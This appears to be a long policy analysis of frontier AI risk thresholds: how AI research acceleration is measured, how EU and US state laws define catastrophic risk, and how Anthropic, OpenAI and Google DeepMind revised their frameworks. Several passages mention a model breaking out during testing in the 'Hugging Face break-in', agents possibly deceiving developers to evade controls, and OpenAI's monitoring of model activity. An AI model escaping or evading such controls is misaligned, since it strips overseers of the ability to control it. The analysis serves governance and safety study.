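In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check this figure because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had checked that person's work.

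Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has probably crossed its acceleration threshold. Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The published evidence doesn't quite support Cotra's conclusion. The best estimate is 1.9, just under the threshold of 2. METR also compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If progress was faster than average during part of the earlier period, the ratio would be lower. But 2 is well within the interval, and Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over its biological threshold only because it couldn't rule this out. By that standard, it should treat the acceleration threshold as crossed too.

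### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But companies also use compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more of this compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

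There is no single correct way to calculate labour's share of a gain in software progress, because labour and research computing each have a larger effect when the other increases. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both doubles the pace of progress. Doubling labour alone would raise the pace from 1 to 1.46, which is 46% of the gain. Doubling computing alone would raise it to 1.37, which leaves 63% of the gain for labour.

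Part of that 37% is also an effect of AI if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, but not if it would have bought the computing power anyway. Anthropic's threshold requires only that a doubling be plausibly due in large part to automation, so even Tadepalli's lower figure might satisfy it.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

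The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both statements could be true. Progress tends to slow as the easy ideas run out, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. Suppose Google DeepMind would have slowed to 80% of its previous rate without AI but stayed at 100% with it. Its index would show no acceleration, even though AI had made progress 1.25 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold would miss this gain because it compares progress with historical rates, not with what would have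 happened without the model.

### Looking for a measure that doesn't depend on opinion

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use pretraining loss to help pace their work. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, and loss measures how badly it predicts that text. Each developer would set a limit and not go past it until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached some milestone. In response, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

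The loss is unaffected by the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make its models much better at research without any change in this measure. The loss also doesn't show whether a gain came from AI assistants or from more chips, so it could help track how fast a company is progressing, but not uplift.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more direct measure, the amount of AI research that AI itself performs. It also proposes measuring how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides up its computing power. The first measure should show whether people are still leading the research, but it does not show how much AI speeds that research up. A model could write 90% of a company's code and speed up research very little if people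 have to spend most of the time saved checking it.

### Is "uplift" the right word?

In the biology trials, a second group worked without AI, so researchers could estimate uplift directly. Frontier developers have no such group, because everyone there uses AI and few would agree to stop. O'Reilly concludes that it has become nearly impossible to measure programmers' gains in controlled studies, because the most enthusiastic users will no longer work without the tools.

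The companies therefore compare the present with the past, and many things besides AI have changed since 2024. Developers have hired more people, bought more chips and learned from one another's methods. Gipiškis and colleagues warn about this problem with before-and-after comparisons, and here it applies to a whole company. Anthropic is also a single case, so nobody can average out the effects of luck over a large sample.

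The word "uplift" fits the automation thresholds even less well. When a model replaces a research team, there is no assisted person whose performance a study could measure. Google DeepMind's names for its two levels, "acceleration" and "automation", describe the thresholds more plainly.

There is still a good argument for keeping the idea of uplift, if not the word. Research would go at some speed without AI, even if no one can observe it, and that speed determines whether restricting a model's use inside the company would slow research down. Faster progress alone doesn't show that AI was responsible, since the cause might be a new data centre.

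A developer could recover part of the missing comparison by giving each new model to some randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others. Teams share code and ideas, which would blur the difference, and a few weeks is short for a research project. The comparison would also measure only what the newest model adds to the previous one, so the developer would have to multiply successive results to estimate the total speedup. If five successive models each made research 1.2 times as fast as the model before, the total would be 1.2^5, or about 2.5 times as fast.

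## How do laws define the dangers?

Lawmakers have defined the dangers mostly by the harm a model might do, and have left companies to decide what level of capability is too high. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have a threshold for AI research uplift, but neither the EU's code of practice nor the three American state laws on frontier models treat such uplift as a danger in its own right.

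The EU's code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which is binding. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same way. California's law has been in force since January 2026, while New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's law. Illinois then largely copied the other two, according to another firm, Wilson Sonsini.

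| | EU code of practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the developer finds | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading human control |
| Deaths or damage | No figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
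| The model's part | For CBRN and cyber, "significantly" lowers barriers or increases impact | "materially contribute" |
| Baseline | None stated | Leaves out information that is public elsewhere in similar form |
| Main duty | Go ahead only if the risk is acceptable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |

### The EU's four systemic risks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every developer following the code must assess:

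- CBRN: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- Harmful manipulation: enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

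For the first two, the code covers both lowering the barriers for malicious actors and increasing the damage they could do. It therefore groups novices and skilled teams together, while most company policies set separate thresholds for them. Unlike those policies, the code also covers accidents. It could apply if a well-meaning researcher followed a model's advice and let a dangerous organism escape, a case that a threshold about people who want a weapon would miss.

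Developers must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code's examples include major accidents and the concentration of power.

Under the EU's code, a danger is more likely to count as systemic if it spreads quickly or is hard to reverse. OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if the danger has similar features. In the code, these features are just "contributing characteristics", which helps to explain why manipulation is on the EU's list but not on OpenAI's.

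### "Catastrophic risk" in three states

Under the State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
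- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition requires both the large-scale harm and one of these three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* wrongly lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. Under that reading, any expert-level help with a weapon would be a catastrophic risk, however small the likely harm.

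The state laws' threshold is still far lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The accidental anthrax release in the Soviet Union in 1979 killed about 70 people, which would meet the states' threshold but not OpenAI's. A dirty bomb that killed nobody could also meet the states' threshold if it contaminated enough property.

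The rule about a single incident matters most for cyber attacks. If a model carried out 200 separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the limit. Prosecutors might argue that the whole campaign was one incident, but the text is unclear on this point.

The cyber clause has a larger gap. Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital network, directs each step, and 60 patients die. On a plain reading, the clause doesn't cover this attack, because a person supervised it throughout. The state laws count expert-level assistance only for CBRN weapons. They therefore cover cyber attacks that a model carries out alone, but not cyber uplift in the original sense, which is help to a human attacker. The EU's code covers both.

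### Contribution and uplift

"Materially contribute" also differs from uplift because it describes the model's part in what happened, not the difference the model made. If trained chemists could have made a nerve agent without a model but had one do much of the planning, the model may have contributed materially without making them any more likely to succeed.

"Expert-level assistance" likewise describes the quality of the help, not how much the user gains from it. The chemical part of the Amazon study found plenty of expert-level instruction but confirmed no material gain. A model with those results might meet this part of the legal definition with no measured uplift.

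The state laws set one explicit baseline by excluding information that the public can already get, in much the same form, without a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to show that information was already available, but not a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy also excluded rival models from its baseline.

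This baseline works well for single facts but badly for most of what makes chatbots useful. If a model combines twenty public papers into a plan and then corrects the user's mistakes, every fact may be public even though nothing in similar form exists elsewhere. The baseline can also change over time, because once someone posts a model's answer on an ordinary website, that answer is available from a source other than a foundation model.

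The phrase "significantly lowering the barriers" in the EU's code implies a comparison, but the code doesn't specify which tools or year to compare with. It mentions human uplift studies only as one possible evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming.

The code's clearest comparisons are with other models. A developer can skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access, if its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". That model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have had its own full assessment. The developer also needn't protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. Both rules are about marginal risk, but a model could satisfy either one while helping people far more than the internet does.

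### What developers have to do

Developers who follow the EU's code must divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. They must allow a safety margin, estimate when their models will reach the next tier, and develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards and assess it again.

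The code does not define the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, stresses this and offers some invented examples. A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The UK's AI Security Institute has since found that the newest models complete nearly all of its tasks of that length. A developer that adopted METR's tier would probably need a harder one now, because the code requires a tier that the model has not reached.

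The state laws contain no equivalent rule against going ahead. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes their thresholds and safeguards, comply with it, and review it every year. They can weaken it if they publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

Enforcement therefore depends largely on what each company has promised. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the first state AI law to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Auditors will check compliance but not whether the developer chose sensible thresholds, so vague thresholds will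 make the audit easier to pass.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in, with nobody hurt and less than $1 billion in damage, would probably be reportable only if the agents had deceived their own developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

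### Federal agreements

The US government has so far relied on cooperation with AI companies. The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), concentrates on cyber attack and calls for classified tests of AI models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary review framework that supports the order. The good reasons for keeping the details of hacking tests secret apply much less to a general description of which abilities count as dangerous.

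On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Axios summed up the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

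The accord could matter more later because the White House is considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois officials can accept compliance with federal rules instead of the state's own if the federal rules are at least equivalent on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting.

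### Why OpenAI has two frameworks

These texts cover some dangers that OpenAI has dropped from its Preparedness Framework or moved to research. OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet its legal duties.

| Danger | EU code | State laws | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named | Named | Threshold | Tiers |
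| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Named | Named | Research only | Discussed, but no tiers of their own |
| Cyber attack | Named | Only without meaningful human oversight | Threshold | Tiers |
| Manipulation | Named | Not named | None | Named, but no tiers |
| Loss of control | Named | Evading control | Research only | Tiers, mostly exploratory |
| AI research uplift | Part of loss of control | Not named | Threshold | Part of loss of control |

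OpenAI says it needs both documents because the Preparedness Framework reflects the company's own view of the most serious risks and sometimes goes beyond the law. The framework can use a different definition of catastrophe and doesn't depend on legal limits for computing power.

OpenAI's compliance document restores manipulation to the list but gives no measurable tiers for it, although the EU's code requires them for all four of its named risks. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing beforehand. The document is only a public summary for the EU's purposes, so the full version OpenAI gives to regulators may contain tiers.

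In one respect, the compliance document is closer to the idea of uplift than the Preparedness Framework is. Its first cyber tier uses publicly available resources as a baseline, and its second specifies that the help goes to "small organizations". The Preparedness Framework's cyber thresholds mention neither a baseline nor a recipient. The compliance document paraphrases California's definition loosely, as more than 50 "fatalities", although the law also counts serious injuries.

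OpenAI has two documents, which makes it harder to tell which of its promises are binding. It has named the compliance document as its framework under California law, so it clearly has a duty to comply with that one. Its promise to halt development at a Critical level is in the other document, the Preparedness Framework. The state could argue that this document is also a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the ban on misleading statements about such risks applies to both. But it is uncertain whether California could penalise OpenAI only for failing to halt.

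A reasonable argument for keeping some promises outside the law is that a company may be more willing to try stricter rules if a mistake doesn't expose it to penalties. The drawback is that the strictest promises may also be the easiest to break.

### Is AI research uplift a legal category?

The EU's code comes closest to recognising AI research uplift. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the possible sources of risk, and it mentions self-improvement and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" under loss of control. Developers consider sources of risk when looking for dangers, but they do not have to set separate tiers for them.

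A company could therefore double its pace of research, with people directing the work throughout, without clearly reaching any danger the laws name. Anthropic's acceleration threshold covers this situation. Under the code, the company would still have to tell regulators how it uses a model to develop other models, and reassess its framework if the way it develops models is about to change enough to make the risks unacceptable.

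The state laws don't mention AI research in their definition of catastrophic risk. Faster research doesn't itself kill people in a single incident, so it could count only if it led to a later event that did, such as a model escaping control. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, and normally send the state a summary every three months. Those summaries could reveal a lot about automated research, but the laws exempt them from public records requests.

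OpenAI's compliance document follows the EU in putting self-improvement under loss of control, which changes what the tiers measure. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can also hide its behaviour from monitoring. If both are required, a model that made research five times as fast but remained easy to monitor would reach Critical in the Preparedness Framework without reaching the compliance document's top tier.

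### Should the law contain a fixed list?

California's legislature argues for common rules in the findings at the start of SB 53. Most major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, but not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient, so the legislature wanted reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". A statutory list also treats companies equally, because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind can drop an item from the law, whereas OpenAI can drop persuasion from its own framework while Google DeepMind adds it.

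Predictability is the other attraction. California has told the officials who review its definitions of frontier models and developers to favour definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can verify. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter also wanted predictability. They recommended updating the chapter on a regular cycle, such as every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases.

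The same experts warned about how quickly fixed rules become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, they wrote that only a handful of models exceeded this limit when the Act passed, but that hundreds might within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for about five to 15 companies.

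The American limit may have the opposite fault. All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. As algorithms improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so the laws may not cover some very capable models.

Both problems concern which models a law covers. The named dangers are less out of date, since CBRN weapons and cyber attack were on the government lists of 2023 and are still the core of these texts. The exception is AI research, which was missing from those lists and is still missing from the state definitions. Officials can recommend changes to any part of New York's law starting in 2028, and to any part of Illinois's starting in 2029. California's yearly review begins by January 2027, but it covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, not the definition of "catastrophic risk".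 The legislature is free to ignore the review's recommendations.

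## Why do the thresholds keep moving, and is that a fault?

Developers can rewrite their own thresholds much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and they revise them often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has published at least four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025, and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

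Some revision is intentional. METR lists regular updates among the common elements of safety frameworks, along with a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. These two elements can conflict, because a company could avoid halting by changing the threshold.

Since 2023, developers have changed the baseline, the wording of the thresholds, the evidence they accept that a model is below a threshold, and what they do when a model reaches one.

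### Baselines that follow the models

Uplift is always a comparison, so a threshold can change its meaning without anyone editing the description of the dangerous ability. Developers currently compare their models with very different things:

| Developer | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | No |
| Anthropic, new weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | No |
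| Google DeepMind, CBRN | No generative AI | Slowly, as other tools improve |
| Reflection, all its categories | Comparable models with published weights | With every release |

Anthropic's baseline has also moved. In its first policy, the company compared its models with search engines and textbooks and excluded other chatbots. By May 2025, the baseline was the online resources of 2023. For new weapons, Anthropic's example is now a world with "only the best AI models as of 2023", which include GPT-4. Any help that GPT-4 could give a weapons team therefore now counts as part of the baseline rather than as uplift. The change is probably small, since the early trials found little benefit from the models of that year.

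Reflection's baseline moves much faster. The company publishes its models' weights, and it assessed its first model, Beam, by whether its release would add to existing risk. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attack and loss of control. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, this rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially increase threats, relative to comparable open models.

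This rating is a poor measure of a model's absolute ability, because a model can outscore most experts on a written test and still count as adding little if other models score higher. In one of Reflection's own tests, Beam scored 48.5% on 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. SecureBio, which publishes the test, reports that even 33% is above the median expert's score. But Beam ranked eighth of the 13 models that Reflection compared.

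The small planning trial from late 2026 used the same kind of baseline, comparing Beam only with a rival's open model. This comparison is relevant to release decisions, but if every developer relies on it, nobody measures the total uplift from AI.

If seven models came out in turn, and each made novices a fifth more likely to succeed at a stand-in task than the model before it, novices using the seventh would be about three times as likely to succeed as novices using the first.

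| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 2 | 7.2% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 5 | 12.4% | 2.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 6 | 14.9% | 2.5 points | 9.9 points |
| 7 | 17.9% | 3.0 points | 12.9 points |

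Each of the seven releases multiplies the success rate by 1.2, so together they multiply it by about 3.6. No release adds more than three percentage points to the one before, far below the ten-point rule in the Amazon study. Measured against the original baseline, though, the seventh release adds more than ten points.

The moving baseline also makes each gain almost impossible to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 6% from one of 5%, a trial would need roughly 8,000 people per group. The last and largest step, from 14.9% to 17.9%, would still take about 2,400 per group. Distinguishing 17.9% from 5% takes only about 90 per group, slightly more than Active Site had in its laboratory trial. Seven trials of ordinary size could therefore each report no significant uplift, even though a single trial could detect the overall effect.

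Fixed baselines can be hard to reproduce. Researchers in 2026 cannot give volunteers the internet of 2021, because websites and search engines have changed and many people have since learned from chatbots. Old AI models are easier to preserve, since a developer can store the weights and run the same model years later. In that respect, "the best AI models of 2023" is a more practical baseline than "the tools of 2021", although it already includes some AI help.

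### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic logs every change to its policy. This table uses that log to sort revisions by whether they made the policy stricter or made it looser or narrower. The sorting is a matter of judgement, and the reading of version 3.3 follows an objection by the blogger thezvi rather than the log.

| Version | Stricter | Looser or narrower |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI research | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically; longer gap between full assessments |
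| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | The most demanding safeguards become recommendations to the whole industry |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as doubling progress |
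| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees can request outside review | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | Threshold for new weapons covers only replacing a specialist |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | AI that only offsets a slowdown in research does not count; fewer staff must receive the full risk reports |

The revisions go in both directions. Since 2026, most entries in the stricter column have concerned what Anthropic must report and who may check it. Those in the looser column mostly concern where a threshold lies or what happens when a model crosses it.

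The AI research threshold has changed more than any other. In October 2024, it covered models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 3.0 described the speed-up as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI doubles what researchers get done or that it doubles the rate at which models improve. In April 2026, Anthropic explained that it meant the second. In the simple model of research described earlier, doubling researchers' labour makes overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. A company whose AI doubled that labour would therefore have crossed the threshold under the first reading but been far below it under the second.

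The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This might explain Google DeepMind's steady index. Anthropic decided that such a case does not cross its threshold, because the trend might simply continue. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

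That reason is coherent, but the revision moves the threshold further from uplift, because even a very large effect of AI does not count unless progress visibly accelerates.

The timing of the February rewrite is harder to defend, because Anthropic adopted a much higher threshold when it could barely rule out that its model had reached the old one. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The version now in force has no entry-level threshold, and the new threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers or have doubled the pace of progress.

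However, the work that the old threshold required continued after the threshold was dropped. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write reports on these risks for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also concedes in its current policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

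OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their wording less often, but in larger steps. In 2025, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" ratings because they had not affected how it ran the framework. This made the framework simpler, but outsiders lost the published scale on which they could see a model approach High. Google DeepMind's April 2026 version added a lower tier and changed the CBRN test from help with scientific protocols to expected harm.

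### When the tests wear out

A developer can keep a threshold's baseline and wording the same and still lose the ability to say that a model is below it, because most tests can give evidence that a model is safe but not that it is dangerous. A model that fails an easy test of a skill that an attack requires is probably not dangerous in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be, because the attack also requires other things. As models pass more tests, the developer loses evidence that they are safe without gaining evidence that they are dangerous.

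On the laboratory test where Beam came eighth, for example, all 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored above the 33% expert reference, and the lowest score was 43.2%. The test can still rank models, but it can no longer show that any of them performs worse than an expert. In cyber attack, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't measure any further improvement.

Anthropic first tried to solve this by choosing the tests in advance and leaving a wide margin. Its first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that it would have warning well before a larger version of the model became dangerous. After a year, Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. It had used observation and rough estimates instead.

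Version 2.0 dropped the prescribed tests and the buffer, and instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Putting the burden of proof on the claim of safety is right when a mistake could be catastrophic, but it also made "we cannot rule it out" a likely result once models began to pass the available tests.

That phrase, or something close to it, has since appeared in several important decisions:

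| Date | Model | Danger | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Known CBRN weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Known biological weapons | OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Automating entry-level AI research | Below the threshold, but increasingly hard to rule out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber attack | OpenAI could not rule it out |
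| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical cyber attack | Threshold met |

The assessment of Astra's cyber attack ability went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding in 25 days. Such a quick change is possible for cyber attack because a working exploit proves that the model can make one. There is no ethical way to get equally direct proof for a biological weapon, so a model can stay at "cannot rule out" indefinitely.

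"Cannot rule out" also hides a great deal of variation. One evaluator might use it for a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold and another for a 90% chance. Developers could remove much of this ambiguity by stating the probability at which they act. Suppose a company thinks that leaving a dangerous model unprotected is 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. It should then apply the safeguards whenever the probability of danger, p, satisfies:

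19 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This gives p > 1/20, or 5%. A published figure would let readers check whether the company had applied the same standard to each model. It would be especially useful for judgements like the one Anthropic made "with some uncertainty" about Claude Fable 5.1.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical, but they don't determine the final decision. An internal group of company leaders weighs the scores with all the other evidence and can call for slower studies with experts. OpenAI's top management can then approve or reject the group's advice.

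### Did OpenAI halt at Critical?

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. At that point it had described a High standard in detail but had not yet written the Critical one. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

The first test of this promise came in August 2026 with Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework used the word "halt".

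OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of tasks involving Astra were still on hold until they met stricter security rules. Safety research was to resume first. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, but some training and testing of Astra already met the new rules and continued. The better-known two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, not to Astra's rating.

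OpenAI did not halt in the ordinary sense of the word. It could argue that the promise did not apply before 1 September, when it concluded that Astra met the threshold. This defence is weak, because OpenAI had treated earlier models as over its biological threshold when it merely could not rule this out. It could also argue that the halt was to last only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it began to impose new ones immediately. This defence is stronger, but OpenAI had published no Critical standard for checking those safeguards, so outsiders cannot tell when, or whether, it met the condition for continuing.

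There was a delay, and it was probably expensive. But work continued under tighter control after the Critical rating, even though the 2025 text had seemed to mean that work would stop at that point. OpenAI released the model two days after giving it the rating.

OpenAI also announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. That understates the 2025 revision, which changed the categories, the levels and the criteria for including a danger. But the revision kept the basic idea from 2023, that the company tests a model, rates it and then decides on safeguards, chiefly with release in mind.

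The Hugging Face break-in exposed a problem with that order, because it happened during testing. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, and was not monitoring the model that broke out. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

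OpenAI now requires monitoring of any reinforcement learning or evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

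The replacement for the old framework has come out in pieces. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". So Astra had reached Critical and gone on sale before OpenAI finished the update, which it had expected to come first. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage, from sealed test environments during research to defences against misuse after release.

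These rules may protect people better than a single halt would, since they apply before anyone has rated the model. But they are harder for outsiders to enforce, because judging whether a company's documentation is good enough takes expertise and access, while anyone can tell whether a company has stopped training a model if the company is honest about it.

Anthropic has been more open about changing what it commits to do when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.0, it kept its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, it separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it could not promise to do the latter alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic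 said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

### What if a rival has no safeguards?

The same worry lies behind the clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards because of a competitor. OpenAI's clause applies if another company releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously. It may then lower its own requirements in that field, but only if it:

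- judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announces publicly that it is making the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim

The last condition allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a lot if a rival's are weak, even though it looks like the main barrier to a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective than the rival.

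The condition about overall risk is much stricter. If attackers try both models, and each blocks them independently, their chances look like this:

| Rival blocks | OpenAI blocks | Attackers who get help from at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50.5% |
| 50% | 51% | 74.5% |
| 0% | 99% | 100% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

Relaxing the safeguards makes no difference only when the rival's model blocks nobody. In practice, the two sets of safeguards would tend to stop the same people, which would reduce the effect, but a half-protected rival would still give OpenAI little excuse to relax its own. The clause makes most sense for a model with published weights, because anyone can remove its protections. Even then, the open model has to be as capable and as easy to use as OpenAI's.

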